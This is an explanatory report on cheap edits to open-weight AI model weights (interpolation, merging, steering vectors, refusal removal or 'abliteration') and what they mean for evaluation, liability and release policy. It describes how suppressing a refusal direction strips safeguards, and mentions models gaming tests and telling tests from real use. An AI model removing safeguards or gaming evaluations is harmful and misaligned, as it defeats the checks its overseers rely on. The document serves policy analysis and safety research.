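# Cheap edits to released AI models and what they mean for provenance, liability, evaluation and release policy

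## Released model weights and the checks made before release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download, run and change it. Further training can change a model, but it takes data, computing time and some skill. Editing the weights directly with arithmetic takes fewer resources. Without any training, someone with a copy can average it with a related model, combine several models into one, strengthen or weaken a behaviour, or remove most of the model's tendency to refuse requests. These edits make it harder to judge whether a model is safe to publish, because developers and outside testers examine the developer's version, and people may be using a different one a week later. The edits also make it harder to tell where a model came from and who should be held responsible for what it does.

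### Weights, activations and checkpoints

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple nodes. Each node multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by the weight, or strength, of the connection it arrived on. The node then adds up the products, makes a fixed adjustment and passes on the result. Suppose a node receives 2 and 3 over connections with weights 0.5 and −1. Its sum is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × (−1) = −2. Changing the second weight from −1 to 1 makes the sum 4. This edit changes one number in a file and slightly shifts everything computed from that node's output, while the software that runs the network and the text the user typed stay the same.

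Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the usual word for weights when people count them), according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley* (Shen, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the file would be 2.8 terabytes, which is far too large for a home computer to run but small enough to fit on a single hard drive.

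Activations are the numbers that nodes pass on. The weights stay fixed while a model is in use, but the activations are computed anew for each text it processes. Some cheap edits change the weights file, while others change only the activations as the model runs. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints and choose one to release.

### How a model learns to refuse

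Training sets the weights, which are the strengths of the network's connections. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely, and it repeats this an enormous number of times. Most of the computing goes into pretraining, when developers run billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the network. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but no set way of responding. Given a question, it continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may not be an answer.

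Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, selected datasets. They give it worked examples to imitate, or they score its outputs and adjust the weights towards those that scored well. This stage includes refusal training. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the term in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* to mean training a model to decline harmful requests.

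*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and that knowledge already in the weights is hard to remove. By the time refusal training begins, the model has already absorbed whatever its data contained about, say, pathogens. Refusal training changes how the model responds when someone asks about them, but mostly leaves the knowledge in place.

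Other safeguards are outside the weights. A product such as ChatGPT adds other components to its models, like a filter that blocks harmful requests, and the company running the service can monitor for misuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads a model's weights gets the refusal training with them, but gets the filters only if the developer supplies them, and can switch them off.

### Closed and open release

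A closed model never leaves computers that its developer controls. Users send text over the internet and receive text back, so the developer can log what they ask, patch the model overnight or withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to have a similar fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked everyone to switch, but it could not have changed or withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines.

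According to AISI, a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses come to light, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. But AISI also counts permanence among the benefits. Users can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the developer, and nobody else can alter or retire their copy. A hospital that builds a tool on downloaded weights can rely on having the same model next year. The policy argument is hard partly because the permanence that gives the hospital this security also prevents the developer from recalling a dangerous model.

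Developers can also release a model in steps. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, on its own paid service on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days it was in effect a closed model, which Moonshot could still have changed or held back. Casper and colleagues favour staged access because it lets the developer watch for uses it did not foresee and revise its plans before it releases the weights.

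Open-weight models are usually not open source, though people often call them that. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Outsiders can alter these models without being able to look up what data they were trained on.

### Capability, disposition and safeguards

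Before releasing a model, a careful developer tests what dangerous things it can do, how it responds when asked to do them, and how well its safeguards hold against someone determined to get around them. Much of this testing is voluntary, though a few governments have begun to require parts of it.

Capability tests measure what a model can do. AISI's cyberattack tests are one example, although the open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were already public. One set of 70 short tasks covers skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, and ranges from tasks a technically minded novice could manage to problems for someone with ten or more years in the field. The model gets five attempts at each task. A longer exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the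 score is the number of steps the model completes unaided. For biological and chemical weapons, the usual concern is uplift, the help a model gives beyond what a person could get from ordinary public sources.

Disposition is what a model agrees to do. Testers measure it by sending harmful requests and counting refusals. Equally capable models can refuse all of these requests or none of them. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

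In practice the two measurements interfere with each other. A model that refuses a task in a capability test scores nothing on it, which looks like inability. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's tests, though not often enough to hold up the testing. Capability scores also tend to understate what a model can do. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance, and Casper and colleagues cite work in which a small amount of fine-tuning and longer reasoning raised a model well above its advertised level.

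Safeguard tests measure how often a model produces harmful output when a tester tries to get around its refusals, for example by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The developers were relying on the safeguards to make up for a worrying capability result, which works as long as the safeguards stay on. The developer of a closed model can keep them on, but with an open-weight model, whoever holds the weights decides whether to keep them. People can therefore accept the same test results and still disagree about a release. Someone who thinks refusals will not last will want the decision to rest on capability alone, while someone who thinks most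 users will leave them in place will give more weight to the model's disposition to refuse.

Even for the exact file that the developer tested, a good result is evidence but falls well short of a guarantee. The same international report describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model performs in the world. Some test questions have leaked into training data. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

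### Who handles a model after release

Many parties can be involved with a single model, as Kimi K3 shows. Its developer is Moonshot, which stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explained in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model. Anyone who modifies it is an editor. A host stores the original or edited file for others to download. Hugging Face is one host, and its listings include edited copies from which someone has removed the refusals, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Hardly anyone owns machines big enough for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, so most people who want such a model use an inference provider, which runs models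 on its own computers and sells access. The user is whoever types the request. An auditor, such as AISI or SaferAI, tests the model from outside.

One company may fill several of these roles. Moonshot, for example, is both developer and inference provider for its own models. The roles are still worth separating because each party can observe different things. A developer can't see how people use a model once they have downloaded it. A host can count downloads, while an inference provider handles every request and could log them all. If a user runs the model on a private machine, nobody else can see that use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a set of recommendations on open-weight AI, uses a coarser division into builders and enablers, evaluators and standard-setters, and implementers and enforcers. It groups developers with the platforms that distribute their models, which is convenient for making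 recommendations but blurs the difference between the party that trained a model and the party that can take a file down.

Casper and colleagues add that open-weight models tend to be modified and redistributed many times, often across borders. Each time, a single actor can introduce a harmful behaviour, and it becomes harder to work out who was accountable.

### How capable open-weight models are

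Most of these issues are urgent because open-weight models are months, rather than years, behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337 points, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

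This lag grows each day until the next open release and then drops. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. The lag has not shrunk steadily, since Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps its own index of general capability, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. All these comparisons leave out models that closed laboratories have built but not released, so the true frontier is probably further ahead.

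The gap is wider in cybersecurity, at six to seven months, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cyber index, against 162 for GPT-5.5, a closed model from April, and 171 for the closed leaders. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. A few months earlier, AISI's separate measurements found a similar gap of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI had seen one of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began when it tested GPT-5.5, and was unsure whether open-weight models would follow. GLM-5.3 has now nearly matched GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index. According to *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its findings, GLM-5.3 also turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update,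 at roughly $1,000 each.

AISI sees the gap as a few months in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare, before similar capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model could at least try to measure how well its safeguards withstand modification by altering the model before release and testing the result. Few have published any such attempt. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tests of a tampered copy, and gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. For the rest, the published results describe a single checkpoint with its refusal training intact, so they don't show how the model behaves after someone changes it.

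## How interpolation, merging, steering vectors and refusal removal change a model

An editor who interpolates takes two checkpoints, A and B, and computes a weighted average of them:

W = (1 − a)A + aB

The editor chooses the number a and applies the formula to each weight separately, which means billions of calculations for a real model. At a = 0 the result is A, at a = 1 it is B, and at a = 0.5 it is the plain average. Suppose a model had only two weights, with A = (2, 0) and B = (4, 2), and the editor picks a = 0.25. The first weight becomes 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 and the second becomes 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. So W = (2.5, 0.5), a quarter of the way from A to B.

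When two models are closely related, a model halfway between their weights behaves roughly halfway between them. This isn't guaranteed, because a model's behaviour depends on its weights in a complicated way. *MI-Distillation* (2026) mixed the weights of models trained to reason at length with those of models trained to answer directly, and compared the reasoning produced at different values of a. Neighbouring values gave similar text, and the text shifted steadily from one style to the other as a moved across its range.

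Reasoning models often write far more working than a question needs, and the user pays for all of it. Interpolation can shorten that working. *OckBench* (2025) mixed the Thinking and Instruct versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a = 0.6. Without any training, the mixture cut out redundant steps and scored 20.0%, a little below the Thinking version but well above the Instruct version's 13.5%. *GRIP* (2026) gives every component in every layer its own value of a, because no single ratio did as well. It finds those values by rewarding short, correct answers, which is a form of training, but it adjusts only the mixing values.

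### Why the two models must be related

Networks that compute exactly the same thing can have very different weights. For example, a layer might have two inputs, x and y, and two nodes. In model A, the first node copies x and the second copies y, so their incoming weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). In model B, the nodes are swapped, with weights (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the next layer's weights are reordered to match, so both models give identical outputs. Averaging the two models gives both nodes weights of (0.5, 0.5). Each node then outputs the mean of x and y, and later layers cannot recover the two separate values.

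A layer of only ten nodes has more than 3.6 million possible orderings, and nothing makes two separate training runs settle on the same one. Models fine-tuned from the same base avoid this problem because their nodes start in the same roles and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls this shared starting point the single most important condition for combining language models. Methods exist for matching the nodes of unrelated networks before averaging them, but they take extra work, and the simple formula still requires identical architectures.

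Distance matters too. Training tries to minimise a model's loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the plain average of two models:

loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (L/8) × (distance between A and B)²

Here L measures how sharply the loss can curve as the weights change. Halving the distance between two models cuts the worst possible penalty for averaging them to a quarter. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have weights that are close together, so the bound on their penalty is low, but for unrelated models it is so high that it rules out almost nothing.

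*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) applies the same theory to Instruct and Thinking models that share a pretrained ancestor. It concludes that any mixture with *a* between 0 and 1 should have a loss at most slightly above that of the worse of the two models. This holds only if the models are connected in the way the theory assumes, and Song and Zheng note that nobody has fully explained why large language models stay so well connected after separate fine-tuning. Very different training settings can push even models with a shared ancestor too far apart. In practice, needing a related model restricts editors little, since developers often publish several versions of one model and other people publish fine-tuned copies.

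### Setting a above 1

The formula can also be written as W = A + a(B − A), which makes it easier to see what happens when a is below 0 or above 1. In the toy example, a = 1.5 gives (2, 0) + 1.5 × (2, 2) = (5, 3), a point beyond B, so the edit exaggerates whatever distinguishes B from A. A negative a exaggerates what distinguishes A from B. For example, a = −0.5 gives (1, −1), a point beyond A.

*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) started from the idea that a model partway through learning human preferences may lie on a line between its starting point and a better model that nobody has trained. If so, moving further along the line gets closer to the better model without more training.

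In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) tested interpolation on a fault that worries developers, in which a model learns to pass its tests without doing what its developer wanted. They trained copies of one model to write programs for competition problems. Some copies were rewarded for passing small test cases alone, which slow brute-force programs can do. Others also had to pass large cases, which only efficient programs can do. Programs from the loosely tested copies more often ran out of time or memory, while those from the strictly tested copies more often gave wrong answers. Interpolating between a loosely tested copy and a strictly tested one reproduced the whole range of behaviour in between, without a separate training run for each point.

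When Zheng and colleagues pushed the edit past the strict copy, time and memory failures kept falling but wrong answers increased. At a = 2, the edited model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average as the strict copy's, over 141 problems that both had solved. The share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat for a between −0.5 and 1.5, although the edit changed which ones the model solved. At more extreme values, the model more often failed to finish its answers within the permitted length, and the solve rate dropped. The safe range was narrower for a 7-billion-parameter model than for the main 32-billion-parameter one.

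Other results suggest that this was a favourable case. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) used two checkpoints from a single training run to predict a later one. Scores on a mathematics competition rose with moderate extrapolation but fell when it went further, because small errors in the estimated direction grow with distance. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), models that generate test scenarios deteriorated quickly once *a* left the range from 0 to 1. Zheng and colleagues made sure that their two copies differed only in the strictness of the tests, but two models taken from a public website usually differ in many ways, and extrapolation exaggerates all of those differences.

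### Merging

Merging extends the same arithmetic to several models. Song and Zheng trace the idea to work from 2018, including a finding that averaging checkpoints from a single training run gave a model that coped better with new data. In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues averaged image models that they had fine-tuned separately from one ancestor. They called the result a "model soup". In the version that worked best, a model went into the average only if it improved the score on held-out data, and the soup coped better than its ingredients with unfamiliar kinds of image. In 2023 Ilharco and colleagues moved the attention from whole models to the differences between them, and called these task vectors:

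task vector = weights of the fine-tuned model − weights of the model it came from

Suppose the original model is again (2, 0). One developer fine-tunes it for mathematics and gets (4, 2), so the mathematics vector is (2, 2). Another fine-tunes it for French and gets (1, 3), so the French vector is (−1, 3). Adding both vectors to the original gives (3, 5), which should be better than the original at both mathematics and French. Subtracting the mathematics vector from the original gives (0, −2), which should be worse at mathematics than the original. An editor can also multiply a vector by 0.5 or 1.5 before adding it, to weaken or strengthen its effect.

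Subtracting a vector can reduce unwanted behavior. Someone can fine-tune a copy of a model on abusive text, take the difference between the two models' weights, and subtract it from the original to make abusive output less likely. Song and Zheng report that researchers have used this to reduce toxic language and bias, but subtracting too much damages general ability.

In the toy example, the two changes also conflict on the first weight. Mathematics training raised it by 2 and French training lowered it by 1, so their sum raises it by 1, which suits neither task. Such conflicts are common. In a merge of three models, *Souper-Model* (2025) found that two donors moved the weight in one direction and the third moved it in the other on about 53% of the active weights.

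TIES, a method from 2023, deals with the conflicts. It first sets the small changes in each task vector to zero, on the assumption that they are mostly noise. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the changes that have that sign. Suppose that none of the changes in the example are small enough to cut. For the first weight, +2 outweighs −1, so TIES keeps +2. The second weight has no conflict, so TIES averages 2 and 3. The merged model is (2, 0) + (2, 2.5) = (4, 2.5).

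DARE, published the following year, instead deletes a randomly chosen share p of the changes in each task vector and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p), so that the expected total stays the same. If p is 0.9, one change in ten remains and becomes ten times as large. Two donors then both keep a change to the same weight only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so their changes rarely conflict. Surprisingly, a model can still work after this, and the usual explanation is that fine-tuning spreads a small amount of information redundantly over a great many weights.

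Whether these refinements help depends on what the editor is merging. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, took four open-weight models with twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions of each, merged them in random groups, and tested the results on 16 standard benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only the oldest, plain addition of task vectors, reliably beat both the original model and the individual fine-tuned versions, and its average gain was generally under 1%. TIES stayed close to the original, partly because Hitit and colleagues applied only a tenth of the combined TIES change. They were also testing whether merging miscellaneous models produces a better general one, which is harder than giving one model two specific skills.

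Developers more often merge models to give them specific skills. *Merge and Conquer* (2026), for example, combines a model's ability to follow instructions with weights adapted to a particular language, which could spare a developer from repeating the instruction training in that language. Song and Zheng write that by 2026 merging had gone from a niche technique to a mainstream part of language-model development, with ready-made toolkits and merged models at the top of public leaderboards. Some developers now merge checkpoints during training as well as afterwards. There is still no reliable way to predict whether a given merge will work, so editors mostly try it and test the result.

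### Steering vectors

Steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main channel for these numbers, the residual stream, which is a long list of numbers held at each position in the text. Each layer reads the list, computes something and adds the result back in. A person with access to the model can add numbers to the list in the same way.

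The usual way to find out what to add is to compare averages. Suppose an editor wants to control sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The editor runs the model on prompts that bring out flattery and on prompts that bring out frankness, and records the activations at one layer. Then

v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Averaging over many examples cancels out most of what the individual texts were about, and leaves the difference that the two sets have in common. If the averages are (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 2) without, then v = (2, −1). Steering adds a multiple of this vector to the activations h while the model is writing:

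h′ = h + cv

With h = (0, 4) and c = 0.5, the steered activations are (1, 3.5). A larger c means more flattery, and a negative c means less.

An editor can add the vector each time the model runs, without changing the weights file. The effect ends when the operator stops adding it. Adding two vectors together to control two traits is unreliable in practice, according to *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026), and even a single vector can give inconsistent results on inputs unlike the ones that produced it. Merging handles combinations better, so the paper shows how to turn fine-tuned weight changes into steering vectors. A small change to the weights shifts the activations nearly in proportion to its size, so one can calculate the direction of the shift and add that to the activations without changing the weights.

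*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to write steering vectors permanently into a model's weights. The method adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. For the kind of input those matrices usually receive, the correction's output points along the steering vector, which steers the model without special software at run time. An editor can add, subtract or combine these corrections like task vectors, but making them takes no fine-tuning. Anyone who copies the edited file also gets the new behaviour.

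The permanent edit often had a stronger effect than run-time steering. Perin and colleagues had a language model score the edited models for each trait, and counted only edits that left the answers reasonably coherent. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, started with a sycophancy score of 3.6 out of 100. Run-time steering raised this to 63.9 and the permanent edit to 94.6, while the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, barely changed. When the aim was to reduce sycophancy from a starting score of 92.1, run-time steering lowered it to 53.7 and the permanent edit to 14.6. On Qwen 2.5, however, run-time steering was very slightly better at adding sycophancy.

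The traits in these tests were mostly bad ones, because developers want to know how to suppress them. The other two in the main experiments were "evil" and a tendency to make things up. Reversing the sign in the same arithmetic strengthens a trait instead. Zhang and colleagues list uses for this family of techniques, including reducing bias, keeping a model in a particular role, improving its handling of other languages, correcting its factual knowledge and improving its reasoning.

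### Refusal removal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined whether refusal, like flattery, corresponds to a direction in the activations. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, refusal largely depended on one direction. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer when that direction was suppressed. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one of Google's Gemma models declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

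Refusals fell when the researchers suppressed the direction and rose when they strengthened it, which is good evidence that the direction plays a causal part. If they had only observed that a model's activations differ when it refuses, the difference might have been a by-product of something else. Arditi and colleagues also showed that the suppression can be made permanent in the weights, with the same effect on behaviour. This edit is commonly called abliteration.

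It fits with how refusal training changes a model's responses but leaves most of its knowledge in place. If refusal depends largely on one direction, an edit can suppress it and leave most of the rest of the model unchanged, though the side effects vary by model.

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has not held up. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method and found many such directions. Some form cones of up to five dimensions, meaning that any mixture of a few basic directions, in positive amounts, also controls refusal. To test whether these were all versions of the same thing, the researchers looked for directions that don't disturb each other when one is changed. Being at right angles doesn't guarantee this, because later layers can mix directions that started out separate. They found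 several that passed the test and concluded that more than one mechanism produces refusals.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 categories of reasons a model might refuse, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions too incomplete to answer and requests that treat the model as a person. Each category had its own direction. On a standard measure of similarity, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the 11 had almost the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for more detail.

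Suppression was more selective. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, the models mostly stopped refusing on safety grounds, but they still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

A model edited to stop refusing may still recognise internally that a request is harmful, even as it answers. *Minionese* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a 2025 finding by Zhao and colleagues that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

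The 2024 paper was wrong about how simple refusal is inside a model, but that is little reassurance to anyone relying on refusals. Even if refusal involves several mechanisms, suppressing one well-chosen direction removed most safety refusals in the models these researchers tested. Those models were small or medium-sized by the standards of late 2026, and the largest current ones may differ.

There are legitimate reasons to make this edit. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because the requests resemble harmful ones, and in the tests by Joad and colleagues, suppressing the safety direction almost eliminated these mistaken refusals. Refusals also lower a model's capability scores, so removing them first helps testers measure more accurately what the model can do. Researchers who study safeguards also need to know how they fail.

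### Access, cost and reversibility

All four edits require access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model can make them only if its developer provides a way. The edits differ in what else they require and what lasting changes they make.

| Edit | What the editor needs | Does the model have to run? | Where the change is | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | Weights of two related models | No | New weights file | Go back to the original file |
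| Merging | Weights of several related models, and usually of their common ancestor | No | New weights file | Go back to the original file |
| Steering | Weights, and control of the software if steering at run time | Yes, to find the direction | Running software or new weights file | Stop adding the vector, or go back to the original file |
| Refusal removal | Weights, and control of the software if the edit acts at run time | Yes, to find the direction | Running software or new weights file | Stop the intervention, or go back to the original file |

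Interpolation takes very little computation. For each weight, the computer multiplies A's value by (1 − a), multiplies B's value by a, and adds the results. At three operations per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 2.1 × 10¹¹ operations. Running a model that uses all its weights takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, for every token (a word or a piece of one). For a model of the same size, this comes to 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Making a new 70-billion-weight model by interpolation therefore takes about as much computation as generating one or two tokens with an existing one.

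An ordinary processor doing 10¹¹ operations a second would finish the arithmetic in about two seconds. Moving the files takes longer, since each parent is 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. The computer can work through the weights a piece at a time, so it doesn't need enough memory to hold a whole model. Each extra donor adds arithmetic, and TIES adds some sorting, but the total number of operations remains a small multiple of the number of weights.

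Steering and refusal removal take more computation because someone has to run the model to find a direction. If the texts used to find a steering vector total 20,000 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations to process them, more than ten thousand times as many as interpolation. That is still a small amount of computation, but the editor now needs hardware that can run the model. *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* puts this at a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, and much more for a large one. Once one person has found the direction and published the edited weights, everyone else can download them without repeating this step.

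*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of changing a trained model partly by how long the change lasts. It classifies run-time steering as transient because the change clears when the session ends, but an operator who stores the vector and applies it every time gets much the same result as a permanent edit. The taxonomy classifies merged models as "lineage-opaque", meaning that nobody can attribute their behaviour to any one parent.

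Undoing an edit is easy for someone who kept the original file. Without the original it depends on what else they know. In the first example, a person who has W = (2.5, 0.5) and also knows B and a can solve for A:

A = (W − aB)/(1 − a) = ((2.5, 0.5) − (1, 0.5))/0.75 = (2, 0)

On a real model, this works up to rounding errors. But someone who has only W cannot recover either parent, because countless pairs of models have the same average. Similarly, a person can subtract an added task vector only if they have it. Permanently removing refusals discards information about the suppressed direction, so the edited file alone isn't enough to restore that information. In every case, reversing the edit is up to whoever holds the copy, and the developer can't force it on copies that other people hold.

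Fine-tuning needs the same access to the weights but far more computation. The usual rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each token of training text, because the computer must run the model and then work backwards to find out how to adjust it. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on a million tokens therefore takes 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, two million times as many as interpolation, and the difference matters for legal rules that count computation. Fine-tuning can teach a model things it didn't know, whereas cheap edits can only recombine or adjust what is already there. It can also strengthen a trait more. On Llama 3.1, Perin and colleagues got an "evil" score of 95.6 from a task vector made by fine-tuning, against 63.3 from their training-free edit, although the fine-tuned version lost 17 points on a test of school mathematics and the training-free one lost less than one. Interpolation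 and merging still need fine-tuned models to work with, and are cheap because somebody else has already paid for the training and published the result.

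## The case for restricting weights whose safeguards can be removed

When a developer releases a model that refuses dangerous requests, other people can edit it so that it complies. Some researchers and officials conclude that developers should hold back the weights of their most capable models until they have safeguards that survive editing. In *Guardrails Under Test*, Hadley (2026) makes one of the fullest arguments for restriction. He directs Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, and he worries mainly about people using models to plan attacks.

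The argument depends on four claims: a release can't be undone, removing safeguards is cheap, open-weight models are becoming more capable, and nobody can observe private use. It is much weaker if any one of them is false. If developers could recall a model, they could release it and withdraw it if problems appeared. If removing safeguards were expensive, only well-funded groups could do it, and those groups have other options. If the models stayed weak, an unrestricted copy would offer little beyond a web search. If someone could see how people used their copies, they could cut off or report dangerous users, as the provider of a closed model can.

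The evidence for these claims is fairly good. Michigan Public reported that by spring 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models with their refusals removed, up from about 600 in 2024, and that making one no longer required a specialist. Capable open-weight models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long run of a simulated cyberattack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it roughly matched. AISI concludes that publishing the weights of models with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

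Most of what is known about misuse of edited models is anecdotal, because private use is hidden. Michigan Public describes someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. In April 2026 members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of edited models, and one member, Andy Ogles, said he was frightened by how easy the models were to get.

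Sceptics point out that terrorists have usually preferred accessible, cheap, simple and adaptable tools, so they may not take up advanced AI. Hadley agrees about the preference but thinks an edited model on a private computer suits it very well. It needs no account and keeps no log that a company could inspect. The largest models don't fit on home computers, but he expects somebody could host an edited one in a permissive country and sell access.

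His organisation has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack, linked to more than 70 deaths. Those cases involved at least 11 AI tools, so they show that attackers use AI but not that attackers depend on edited models.

### The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark

Hadley's organisation built the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark to measure how models respond to would-be terrorists, and ran a pilot in 2026. The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse on the organisation's list. Each prompt was a single question with no follow-up, and the testers did not try to get around refusals. They phrased requests with a stated intention to cause harm, with no stated purpose, or as research.

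The graders also measured uplift by searching the web for the same question, compiling what a competent person could find in a similar time, and judging how much the model added. About a third of responses gave usable help beyond the search results.

Models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, which a careless grader might count as safe. Models complied more often when requests were presented as research (42%) than when the same requests declared a harmful intention (17%).

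Two of the 27 models were publicly available copies from which third parties had removed the safeguards. One complied with 89% of requests and the other with 100%.

This is weak evidence about edited models in general, because the testers included only two and picked them as a worst case. The 57% figure is an average over all 27 models, so it doesn't measure the effect of an edit, which is the difference between an edited copy and its own original. Compliance is also different from uplift, because a model that agrees to everything may still give wrong answers. Hadley wants testers to score the two separately. He acknowledges that removing refusals can make a model perform worse, especially a very large one.

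*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), Tech Against Terrorism's launch statement, notes that the pilot was also limited to English prompts. It calls the results a conservative floor because real users can rephrase and keep trying. That is probably right for the unedited models, but an edited model that already complies with every request can't comply more often.

The results for unedited models complicate the case for restriction. If models already help in many cases with their safeguards in place, removing those safeguards adds less danger than it would if the safeguards worked well. The open-weight models also did not all do worse than the closed ones. The two safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Hadley's objection to open release therefore rests less on how models behave when released than on the fact that nobody can correct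 every copy afterwards.

### Attempting removal before release

Hadley proposes that before developers publish a frontier model's weights, they should try to remove its safeguards and publish the results. If removal works and the model is highly capable, he thinks a controlled release or no release may be proportionate. He estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether the safeguards can be removed. He knows of no major open-weight release whose developer has published such a test, although OpenAI's adversarial fine-tuning of gpt-oss came close.

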